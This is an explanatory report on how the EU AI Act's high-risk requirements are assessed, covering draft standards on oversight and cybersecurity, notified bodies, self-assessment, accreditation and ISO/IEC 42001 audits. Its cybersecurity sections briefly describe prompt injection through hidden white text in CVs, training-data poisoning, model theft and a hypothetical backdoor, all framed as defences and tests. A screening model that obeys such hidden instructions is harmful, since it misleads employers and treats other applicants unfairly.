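According to StandICT.eu's catalogue, prEN 18229-2 contains requirements and guidance on transparency and is not specific to any sector. Its drafters therefore cannot write comprehension questions for recruiters, but they could require each provider to run a comprehension test and report the results. If they only require providers to include the listed contents, assessors can fail a provider for omitting the recall figure but not for explaining it badly.

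### What an oversight standard can make a provider build

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, to interpret, disregard or change its output, and to stop it. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to put in place. The deployer must choose people with the competence, training and authority to carry them out.

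prEN 18229-3, which DIN opened for comment in Germany from August to October 2026, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. DIN's contents list also has clauses on how much time people have to react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible, and overload. A recruiter has days to correct a ranking, while a surgeon supervising a robot may have less than a second.

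The draft has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. A recruiter using CV-sorting software disregards a ranking by reading the CVs in another order, and overrides a rejection by changing it to an invitation. Reversing a rejection is harder, because once the software has automatically emailed it, the applicant may accept another job before the recruiter can apologise and invite her. The company could make reversal easier by delaying the emails for two days.

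An assessor can test all these functions in an afternoon. The assessor overrides 20 recommendations and checks that the software invites those 20 people, that nothing later restores the original decision, and that the log records each change. The software fails the test if any one of the overrides fails.

### Whether people use the override

Testing the button does not show whether a recruiter would ever press it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, can make people accept a recommendation they would have rejected on their own.

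In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants selected white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 percent of cases. They were always free to override the AI, but this did little to protect the candidates.

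Training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received the model's ordinary advice, while the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the other group's cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second.

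Both experiments used artificial conditions in which nobody lost a job or received the wrong treatment. Experienced recruiters with time to read every CV might do better. The trial with physicians was small and had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the training helped. But the experiments show that an assessor cannot infer effective oversight from a working button and a training certificate.

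How many of the software's mistakes recruiters catch also matters for the provider's risk management. If the software ranks 1 in 100 qualified applicants too low and recruiters catch half of these mistakes, as the provider assumed, they wrongly reject 1 in 200 qualified applicants. If they catch only a tenth, they wrongly reject about 1 in 111.

prEN 18229-3 has a clause on testing for automation bias, and the Joint Research Centre expected the standards to define criteria for testing whether oversight works, with people taking part where necessary. A provider could do this by planting mistakes. Suppose 60 recruiters each judge 50 CVs, including 10 from qualified applicants whom the software wrongly advises them to reject. Half of the recruiters see the advice and half do not:

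| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants with wrong advice whom recruiters accept, out of 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Share of wrong advice that recruiters correct | Not applicable | 40% |
| Share assumed in the provider's risk estimate | Not applicable | 50% |

The software's advice made these recruiters worse at recognising qualified people, and they caught fewer mistakes than the provider had assumed. An assessor could therefore reject the provider's risk estimate without deciding what level of oversight is "effective" in general. The standard would only need to require that the test support the figure in the risk management file. It should also require providers to report how often recruiters overturned correct advice, because a recruiter who overrode all the advice would catch every mistake.

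The result would probably make the software look better than it would in normal use, because mistakes are common in this test and recruiters know that someone is watching them. In an office with 400 applications to read in a morning, they may pay less attention. The provider can monitor their attention after the sale by checking how long they spend on each CV and how often they change a recommendation. But a low override rate could mean either that the software is good or that nobody is checking.

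Biometric identification shows how a standard could make oversight more specific. prEN 18229-3 has clauses on technical means of preventing the release of unreviewed matches and on the independence of the two reviewers that the Act generally requires. An assessor can try to release a match with only one approval and see whether the system blocks it. The reviewers' independence is just as important. If each reviewer approves 20 percent of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will approve only 4 percent, compared with 20 percent if the second reviewer always copies the first.

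### What the cybersecurity draft asks for

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities, for example by hiding text in a CV that instructs screening software to recommend the applicant. The May 2026 version of prEN 18282, the draft CEN circulated on this subject, covers five problems: poisoned training data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each problem, the draft has separate clauses on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it.

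Three of these attacks could affect CV-sorting software as follows:

| Attack | Example | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds invented CVs to the training data, so that the software learns to favour graduates of one training course | Restrict who can add data, and examine unusual patterns before training |
| Manipulated input | An applicant hides instructions in white text on a white page | Process only the text that a recruiter can see |
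| Model theft | A competitor submits thousands of CVs and uses the scores to train a copy | Limit the number of requests from each customer |

An assessor can check that the company has implemented such measures, but it is harder to establish whether they are sufficient. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But according to its introduction, some techniques are not mature enough for every system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. That is realistic for a field in which defences often fail, but the assessor still has to judge whether the justification is good enough.

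The draft is also somewhat inconsistent about whose harm counts as a risk. It takes its general definition of risk from the Act, but a note on cybersecurity risk refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization". A provider that followed the note too closely could spend most of its security budget on preventing theft of the model, which would mainly hurt the company, and leave little to protect the CVs used to train it, even though their theft would hurt the applicants. The draft reduces this danger by feeding its results into the system's overall risk management, which has to cover harm to people.

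### Testing against an attacker

prEN 18282 includes its own clause on testing. It covers resistance to poisoning, manipulated inputs and confidentiality attacks, as well as red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. It also addresses when to repeat tests, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. All of this takes up only about three pages, which leaves little room for a detailed procedure for each attack. Portail Qualité's list of JTC 21's major projects contains no separate test specification for cybersecurity, although ISO and IEC are developing a general series on testing AI.

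Writing such a specification is difficult because attackers adapt. Suppose the company hides 500 different instructions in CVs and none of them changes a recommendation. If it had tested 500 random typos with the same result, it could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 167 such typos would change a recommendation. It cannot make the same claim about attacks, because attackers do not choose instructions at random. Someone who finds one that works can publish it, and a thousand applicants may use it the next day.

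The result of a security test also depends on what the testers know. A tester who has the model's internal parameters can search for weaknesses systematically, while one with an ordinary customer account has to guess. Two assessors who test the same software under different assumptions about access could therefore correctly reach opposite verdicts.

A standard could at least specify those assumptions. For example, it could require that two qualified testers get an ordinary account and five working days, and that the software fail if they move any unqualified applicant above the cut-off by altering only the CV. Better testers would still find more, so the result would be less repeatable than a check of the logs, but everyone would know what kind of attack the software had withstood.

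The goal in this example applies to the whole system, as the Joint Research Centre recommended, because defences inside a model or dataset cannot be expected to work perfectly. The software passes if another component removes the hidden text before it reaches the language model, even if the model might follow the hidden instructions if it received them.

### Other routes to compliance

prEN 18282 covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves out ordinary ones, such as a stolen administrator password. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, covers many of those. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that falls within its scope is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's processes satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer must also demonstrate in its EU declaration of conformity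 that the product achieves the level of protection that Article 15 requires. It therefore cannot ignore poisoned data just because its passwords are secure.

This route is available only for products that the Cyber Resilience Act covers. The Act excludes medical devices and probably does not cover CV-sorting software that employers use only through a website, but it would cover a version that they install on their own computers.

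The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The standard sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to the end of its life. More detailed standards for particular products will follow. A maker of installed CV-sorting software could use the standard to organise its security work, but would still need to test for hidden instructions.

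ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The standard, announced in January 2026, groups these requirements under 13 principles that run from design to end of life. Providers can use it now, while prEN 18282 is still a draft. But EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15, because the Commission addressed its standardisation request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI. A provider could cite it in its technical documentation as one of the other standards it applied.

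Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system can instead be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 through certification. The system must have a certificate or statement of conformity under a scheme based on the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and the scheme's reference must be published in the Official Journal. As with harmonised standards, the presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers.

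The first EU cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, certifies products like chips and smart cards. If the maker of a surgical robot used a certified chip to store its encryption keys, the certificate would be good evidence that the keys were safe. It would not cover the images used to train the robot's AI, so the maker would still have to show that nobody had tampered with them.

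## How conformity assessment works and who may carry it out

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone has to gather evidence on its risk, data, accuracy, oversight and security, and decide whether that evidence is good enough. For most of these systems, the provider decides alone. A notified body takes part only for some biometric systems and some AI in regulated products.

### Three routes to the market

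Article 43 of the AI Act determines which conformity assessment procedure applies to a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include those used for recruitment, education and credit scoring, must go through internal control under Annex VI. The maker of CV-sorting software therefore assesses its own product. It may also pay for a voluntary certificate, but that does not replace the self-assessment.

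Point 1 of Annex III covers biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. If the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, it can choose between internal control and an assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. Otherwise it must go to a notified body.

AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own law, so a surgical robot goes through the medical device procedure. A system covered by both a product law and Annex III also follows the product law's procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, requires the product assessment to cover the AI Act's essential requirements and the provider's quality management system. Annex VII's rules on access to data and extra tests already applied to these products. The Omnibus also applies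 the annex's rules on auditing the quality management system, during the assessment and afterwards.

That change closed a gap. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body mapped the procedures in the product laws and found that many examine the product without auditing the company behind it. They argue that a one-time look at the product is inconclusive for AI that keeps learning or that nobody can fully predict. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have added the audit but, for some products, dropped the compulsory checks on the AI system itself. The adopted text requires both the audit and the checks.

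Medical device law leaves another gap because it exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, even in its higher risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the AI in these devices is subject to neither the essential requirements nor assessment by a notified body, because AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment.

### How a missing standard changes the route

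For biometric systems and some products, whether an outside body assesses the system depends on the state of the standards. The table compares three examples: face-recognition software that football stadiums use to spot banned fans (where the law allows it), CV-sorting software, and a ride-on toy car that uses AI to brake before hitting a child. Under toy law, manufacturers don't need a notified body if they follow harmonised standards.

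| Standards on the essential requirements | Face recognition | CV sorting | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover every requirement, and the provider applies them in full | Provider chooses | Provider | Manufacturer may assess it alone |
| Missing for one requirement, with no common specifications | Notified body | Provider | Notified body |
| Available, but the provider applies only part | Notified body | Provider | Notified body |
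| Cited with a restriction | Notified body, for the restricted part | Provider | Probably a notified body |

The second row is closest to the present situation, because the Commission has not cited a standard for any of the essential requirements. If cited standards still don't cover all of these requirements on 2 December 2027, all makers of high-risk biometric systems will need a notified body.

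A provider might argue otherwise, because Article 43(3) requires standards "covering all requirements" for products, but Article 43(1), on biometrics, does not contain those words. The stadium company could then say that it has applied every standard that exists. On that reading, a single standard on logging would be enough to let the company assess the accuracy of its own system, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

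Whether the toy car is high-risk is also debatable, since its manufacturer can avoid third-party assessment by following standards. Jacobs and colleagues argue that it must be, because the rule in Article 43(3) would otherwise never apply. A recital in the Omnibus supports them by describing products that contain a high-risk AI system and whose manufacturers may still rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body.

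These rules depend on whether standards exist, not on how specific they are. Once the full set is in the Official Journal, the stadium company can do without a notified body, even if the accuracy standard only requires it to justify an error limit it chose itself. A vague standard would then let the company avoid outside assessment without having to meet a definite criterion.

A company that makes CV-sorting software assesses its own product, even when there is no standard. In that case, it checks the software directly against the legal requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy". Article 43(6) allows the Commission, without new legislation, to require notified bodies to assess this and other systems in points 2 to 8. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

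### Self-assessment under Annex VI

Internal control consists of three checks, which Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) sets out in as many sentences. The provider:

1. verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17
2. examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements
3. verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation

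In the third check, the CV-sorting company might find that nobody has scheduled the monthly comparison of rejection rates by age that its documentation describes. It would have to fix this before signing the EU declaration of conformity, affixing the CE mark and registering the software in the EU's database.

Annex VI sets no minimum number of tests and no format for the result. It also does not require the software to be checked by someone other than the engineer who built it, though a careful company will separate the two roles anyway. The company has an advantage over any outsider because it already has all the data and knows where the software tends to fail. But it also has the most to lose if the assessment finds, a week before launch, that the software does not comply.

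Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VI also has no equivalent of the periodic audits that a notified body carries out. The company's duties under Article 17 continue, but no assessor periodically checks whether it still performs them.

### Who checks a self-assessment afterwards

That task falls to the market surveillance authorities. They can demand the technical documentation, the datasets and, in some circumstances, the source code. Anyone, including a rejected applicant, can complain to them, and they also receive reports of serious incidents.

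Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation. Since the Omnibus, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider if necessary. Their access is useful because an equality body may hear from many rejected applicants who each thought they were the only one.

If the CV-sorting company built the software on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office takes the place of the national authority. The AI Office may inspect the company's premises, bring in outside auditors and order the company to explain the system. When a national authority reports a well-founded suspicion, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

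These checks happen after the sale, and only to the systems an authority picks. Rejected applicants rarely know which software was used, so complaints are an unreliable way to find the worst products. An authority could get a better picture by asking for the test results of a random sample of registered systems each year.

### What a notified body does under Annex VII

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes a much longer procedure. The maker of the stadium software would go through it as follows.

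A company may apply to any notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, however, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The company submits its quality management documents, a list of all the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. It also declares that it has not lodged the same application with another body, so it cannot apply to several and keep the most favourable decision. It can still apply first to the body with the most lenient reputation, and it has some influence as the paying customer. The Act's main protections against this are its requirements that notified bodies be independent and inform each other of refusals.

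The notified body audits the quality management system to determine whether it satisfies Article 17, then gives a reasoned decision. A company that follows EN 18286 will have most of the records ready.

The notified body checks the technical documentation against the essential requirements. Small and mid-sized companies may fill in a simplified documentation form, which the notified body must accept.

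The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data when its task requires it, through a remote connection if appropriate. Suppose a company reports that its face recognition software made 4 false matches in a test on 40,000 faces, or 1 in 10,000. At a stadium with 30,000 fans, the software would wrongly flag about three people. The notified body then finds in the data that only 400 of the faces belong to Black women, and that 2 of the 4 false matches are among them. That is 1 in 200, though two errors are too few to establish a rate.

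The notified body can require more evidence or more tests, and must test the system itself if the company's tests do not satisfy it. In this example, it asks for 10,000 more faces of Black women and finds 40 false matches, or 1 in 250. The rate is now reasonably certain, but the notified body still has to decide whether that rate is "appropriate", and no cited standard helps with that decision. Another competent body could reach the opposite verdict from the same 40 errors.

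The notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and submitted a reasoned request. Trade secrets law still applies. The notified body might need this access if it suspected that someone had trained the software to ignore anyone wearing a particular pattern, since ordinary tests would almost certainly miss that.

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which may include conditions. For systems listed in Annex III, the certificate lasts at most four years before renewal. If the system does not conform, the notified body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. If it fails because of its training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

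**Surveillance.** The notified body returns for periodic audits, and may also visit the premises where the company develops the software and run further tests. Annex VII does not specify how often the audits take place, so one body might come every year and another every three.

The notified body has full access to data, but Article 4a bans sharing the data on ethnic origin that a provider processes to detect bias. The Act does not resolve this conflict. The notified body could write the code for the bias calculation, have the provider run it, and receive only the totals for each group.

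The AI Office is responsible for the third-party assessment if the provider built its biometric system on its own general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf but is paid directly by the provider. The AI Office also supervises the system after it is sold. It may be slower to find fault with a system that passed an assessment done in the Office's name. But it can withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly, which a provider hiring the body itself would have little reason to do.

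### How an assessor becomes a notified body

An organisation applies to the notifying authority in its own member state to become a notified body. The organisation must be independent of the providers it assesses, so it may not design high-risk systems or advise on them. It also needs liability insurance and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data and the essential requirements. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the organisation is accredited, and two months if it proved its competence in another way.

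A notified body's designation covers only particular kinds of AI. A new annex to the Act lists 22 codes for these: eleven for product laws, three for biometric uses and eight for types of technology. The codes should prevent a body from certifying face recognition when its expertise is in other areas. To assess the stadium software, a body would need the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video. AI agents come under a code for emerging technologies.

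Many notified bodies already work under the product laws. Until they are designated under the AI Act, they may assess the AI in those products if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They have to apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus lets them use a single application for both designations where the product law provides for this, and a body that covers several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

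It is unclear whether this temporary power continues after that date. The article sets only a deadline for applying, but a recital describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the recital is right, the power ends about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, and a medical device assessor still waiting for its designation in August 2028 could not assess a surgical robot's AI. Recitals are not legally binding, so the article's wording should prevail, but an assessor would be unwise to rely on that.

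### Which accreditation standards apply

Assessors usually prove their competence through accreditation, for which there are several international standards. If each country chose a different one, notified bodies would have to meet different requirements for the same job. *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (May 2026), a report by European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, therefore names a preferred standard for each procedure. Accreditation bodies have had to use these standards since April 2023, unless the notifying authority has published another choice.

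| Standard | Applies to | Role in assessments under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Preferred for Annex VII and for most procedures in the product laws |
| EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Preferred for some product procedures based on quality assurance alone, if the auditors also know the product |
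| EN ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Applies to inspections that a product certifier carries out |
| EN ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Applies to tests that a product certifier carries out |

European Accreditation chose 17065 for Annex VII because the procedure includes an assessment of the technical documentation as well as an audit of the quality management system. This choice is sensible because an auditor accredited only under 17021-1 could confirm that the stadium company has a test procedure, but might not notice that 400 faces are too few. The national bodies still have to agree on which clauses of 17021-1 a product certifier must follow when it audits a quality management system.

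Some members of the association objected that assessors often need professional judgement, which 17065 does not mention. The project team replied that the standard's general requirement of competence covers it. That may be true, but accreditation then confirms only that an assessor has people qualified to make a judgement, and does nothing to make different assessors reach the same one.

Notified bodies for medical devices are an exception because they do not use accreditation to demonstrate competence. An assessor of surgical robots may therefore have proved its knowledge of AI quite differently from an assessor of stadium software.

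### Whether there will be enough assessors

Member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the AI Act since August 2025. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists the notified bodies and what each has been notified for. The Omnibus doesn't give the number of notified bodies, but it cites delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

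The need for notified bodies is smaller than the number of high-risk systems suggests, since systems for recruitment, education and credit scoring do not require one. Biometric providers will probably be the first to have trouble finding one. Because the standards are missing, they must use a notified body. The temporary power of existing notified bodies covers only AI in products, so biometric providers need a body with a new designation by December 2027.

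AI assessments could face the same delays as medical device assessments. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to move older devices to its new rules, largely because notified bodies could not process all the applications in time. The same organisations will also have to assess the AI in those devices, and they will compete with technology companies for the people who can do it.

A shortage of notified bodies to assess face recognition would also affect job applicants. The Commission must consider the capacity of notified bodies before it extends third-party assessment to systems such as CV-sorting software, so a shortage would be a reason to let providers keep assessing that software themselves.

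### The standard on conformity assessment itself

In the tenth item of its standardisation request, the European Commission asks for procedures and processes for assessing AI systems and quality management systems, whether the provider or a third party does the assessment. It asks for harmonised standards on the other nine subjects, but for this one it would also accept another type of document, such as a technical specification.

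JTC 21's draft standard on conformity assessment is prEN 18285. VDE, which tests and certifies products, expects it to divide an assessment into phases with checkpoints, list the types of evidence for each requirement, and separate the provider's tasks from the assessor's. Even if the Commission cites the standard, it will probably not give a presumption of conformity, because Article 40(1) does not cover the part of the Act containing Article 43, which sets out the conformity assessment procedures.

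Without it, assessors have only the Act's brief instructions. One notified body could issue a certificate after reading the stadium company's test report and finding it satisfactory, while another could first spend three weeks testing the software on its own collection of faces. Annex VII permits both approaches, and a stadium that sees only the certificate could not tell which one was used.

The standard could remove much of this difference by specifying how many test records an assessor must recalculate, when the assessor must run its own tests, which faults rule out a certificate and how often to repeat the audit. For self-assessments, it could require someone who did not develop the system to sign the result. Whether 1 in 250 is too many false matches would remain a matter for the standards on accuracy and risk.

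Some guidance already exists, though it does not bind notified bodies. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a 2024 European technical report that reviews existing schemes for gaps and discusses how ISO/IEC 17065 could apply to AI. AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* covers the procedure for each type of system, as well as reassessment after a substantial modification.

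### When another company has the evidence

Many providers build on a general-purpose model that they rent from another company. The provider remains responsible for the whole system, but it may never have seen the model's training data. The table shows how the evidence could divide for CV-sorting software:

| Question | What the provider can show | What only the model's developer knows |
|---|---|---|
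| How often does the software wrongly reject people? | Results on its own test CVs | Whether those CVs were in the model's training data |
| Are the training data suitable? | The data it used to adapt the model | The origin and selection of the original data |
| Is the software in use the version that passed the test? | Its own version records | Changes to the model that the developer did not announce |
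| Has anyone tampered with the model? | Tests for known attacks | Who had access to the model and its data |

The provider can check a lot by testing the finished system, because an error harms an applicant equally whichever company caused it. But if the model was trained on the test CVs, the results may overstate how well the system works, and the provider cannot detect this from the results alone. It could avoid this problem by writing new CVs for the test.

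For the rest, it depends on the developer and on the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between them. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus also allows authorities to fine breaches of the duty. Previously, a small recruitment company had little leverage when negotiating with one of the largest AI developers.

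The agreement only has to include what is "necessary", and the two companies may disagree about what that is. It does not have to include the training data or the model's parameters. Under Annex VII, a notified body "shall be granted" access to data and, if needed, to the model, but the annex does not specify who must grant it. A maker of X-ray software cannot hand over parameters it does not have. It should negotiate access for its notified body before it chooses a model, because it will have far less bargaining power once its product depends on one.

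The rule on retraining is also awkward for these companies. If a notified body refuses a certificate because of the original training data, the X-ray company cannot retrain the rented model itself, so it would have to persuade the developer to do so or switch to another model. The Act does not settle how far the data requirements in Article 10 apply to a general-purpose model that someone else trained, so notified bodies may well differ on when such a refusal is justified.

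A company can also become a provider by giving an existing AI system a high-risk purpose. If a recruitment agency adapts an office chatbot to rank applicants, the agency takes over the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Most makers have good reason to include that restriction in their terms of use, and the agency would then have to produce all the evidence itself or find another chatbot.

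### When a system changes after the assessment

A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or intended purpose. It requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current customer uses the modified system.

For systems that keep learning after the sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. For example, the CV-sorting company might plan to retrain its software every month on recent applications. Its documentation could state that it releases an update only if the software wrongly rejects at most 5 in 100 qualified applicants overall, and at most 7 in 100 in any age group:

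| Update | Wrongly rejected, overall | Wrongly rejected, over 55 | Within the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.2 in 100 | 6 in 100 | Yes |
| April | 4.0 in 100 | 9 in 100 | No |

The company can release the March update without a new assessment. The April update is better on average but worse for older applicants, so the company should keep the March version. If it releases the April update anyway, it can no longer claim to have planned the change, and the higher error rate for older applicants may well affect compliance.

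An assessor can check each update against a plan like this. But the Act does not specify how detailed a plan must be, and a company might write only that it will "improve performance through regular retraining", which would cover almost any update. The US Food and Drug Administration, which accepts similar plans for medical devices, recommends that manufacturers describe each planned modification, how they will test it and its likely effect on risk. prEN 18285 or the quality management standard could require the same.

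The plan should also compare each update with the version that passed the assessment. If it allowed each update to be half a percentage point worse than the previous version, six updates could raise the error rate from 3% to 6% without breaking the rule.

The assessment route determines who decides whether a change is substantial. Under Annex VII, the provider must inform the notified body of any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate. Under Annex VI, the provider itself decides whether a new assessment is needed, and it would have to spend time and money on one.

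Rented models complicate this further, because the developer may replace the model while the provider changes nothing, and the Act's definition covers any change to the system, whoever makes it. The CV-sorting company can prepare by fixing the model's version in its contract and by including in its original plan a switch to a newer version, with the tests that version must pass first. If the developer then withdraws the old version at three months' notice, the company knows which tests to run. If the new version fails, the company must find another model within those three months or stop offering the software.

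## Certificates and assessment catalogues already in use

Providers can get an outside assessment of their AI now, without waiting for the European standards. Certifiers already audit companies against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and several institutes have written their own criteria for AI products or for how companies develop them. Medical device assessors share a list of questions about AI. What a buyer can learn from these assessments varies a lot.

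### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit runs

Two standards govern the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to everyone who certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, the Indian board that accredits certifiers, reproduces most of both standards.

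A maker of CV-sorting software that wants a certificate first defines the scope in a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted and justifies any it has left out. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. But a company with two products can have the management of only one certified.

In stage 1 of the audit, auditors read the company's policies, risk assessment and other required documents to see whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and sample records to check whether the company follows its own rules. For example, if its procedure requires a bias test before every release and the auditors find a release without one, they record a nonconformity.

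The certifier can issue the certificate only after verifying that the company has corrected any major nonconformities. For minor ones, an acceptable plan to correct them is enough. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to certify. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each of the first two years and a full audit before it expires.

Auditors can easily miss things because they work from samples, and their report must include a disclaimer about this. If a company skipped the bias test for 6 of its 60 releases, auditors who picked 5 releases at random would find no skipped test 58 percent of the time.

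ISO/IEC 42001 sets no error limits either. One of its controls requires a company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and to specify criteria for doing so. A company can satisfy that control whether its limit is 5 wrongful rejections in 100 or 20.

The auditors may also see less than a notified body would. Before the audit, the company tells the certifier which records, source code or raw data it considers too sensitive to share. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company grants access.

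### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of the certifier

Each auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that included AI management system audits
- recent audit experience under supervision, amounting to at least ten days or three full audits of management systems

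The team as a whole must also know about data quality, bias and the client's technology, and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. These requirements suit the job of auditing procedures. One year of AI experience is little preparation for judging whether a test set is large enough, though the certifier can bring in a technical expert.

Audit team leaders are supposed to have trained under someone who has already done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so when the standard came out, so experience of information security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication. Some early certificates may therefore come from teams whose leaders trained on information security audits.

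To keep certifiers independent, ISO/IEC 42006 bars them from advising their certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also bars them from doing these clients' internal audits, even under another name. They may teach public courses with generic content, and they may check whether a client is ready for certification if the check has no other purpose.

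LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, offers both ISO 42001 certification and help in preparing for it, including a "blank audit" to find discrepancies that the client can fix beforehand (*ISO 42001 certification*). LNE would have to limit that service carefully to stay within the rule on readiness checks.

### Uptake and legal effect

Some large AI companies obtained certificates early, including Amazon Web Services in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. A reliable total for 2026 is hard to give because certifiers don't have to publish a list, though they must tell anyone who asks whether a particular certificate is valid. A total also wouldn't show how many AI systems the certificates cover, because each company proposes its own scope.

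An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal and considers it unsuitable for Article 17.

Under the certification rules, auditors must determine whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations, but according to a note, the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". For the CV-sorting company, auditors would check that someone keeps track of the AI Act's requirements and acts on them, but would not decide whether the software's accuracy is "appropriate". The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, so the company may mention the certificate on its website but may not put the certifier's mark on the software.

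### The Fraunhofer catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue that can serve as a starting point for assessing the product itself. The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS first released it in German in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and the balance between the system's autonomy and human control.

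The assessment works from the possible harm down to specific criteria, then from the evidence back up to a verdict. The examples in the table show how the CV-sorting company might apply it to fairness:

| Step | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protection requirement | Rates the possible harm as low, medium or high | High, because a wrongful rejection can cost someone a job |
| Risk analysis | Identifies who might suffer and sets an objective | No unjustified disadvantage for older applicants |
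| Criteria | Chooses a metric and a target | Wrongful rejection rates by age differ by at most 2 percentage points |
| Measures | Documents what it did to the data, the model, the surrounding software and its operation | Reweighted the training data and tested on new CVs |
| Overall assessment | Compares the results with the criteria | The difference is 1.5 points |
| Assessment across dimensions | Weighs remaining gaps and trade-offs | Overall accuracy fell by 1 point |

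If the company rates a dimension as low, it can skip the remaining steps for that dimension. It can never rate reliability as low, because a system whose mistakes did not matter could be replaced by one that gives random answers.

The first fairness criterion requires the company to define the groups at risk, choose a definition of fairness, derive a metric from it and set a target interval. The company must justify each choice in detail. The catalogue suggests 19 definitions, including equal error rates and equal selection rates, so whether the software passes can depend on which definition the company chooses.

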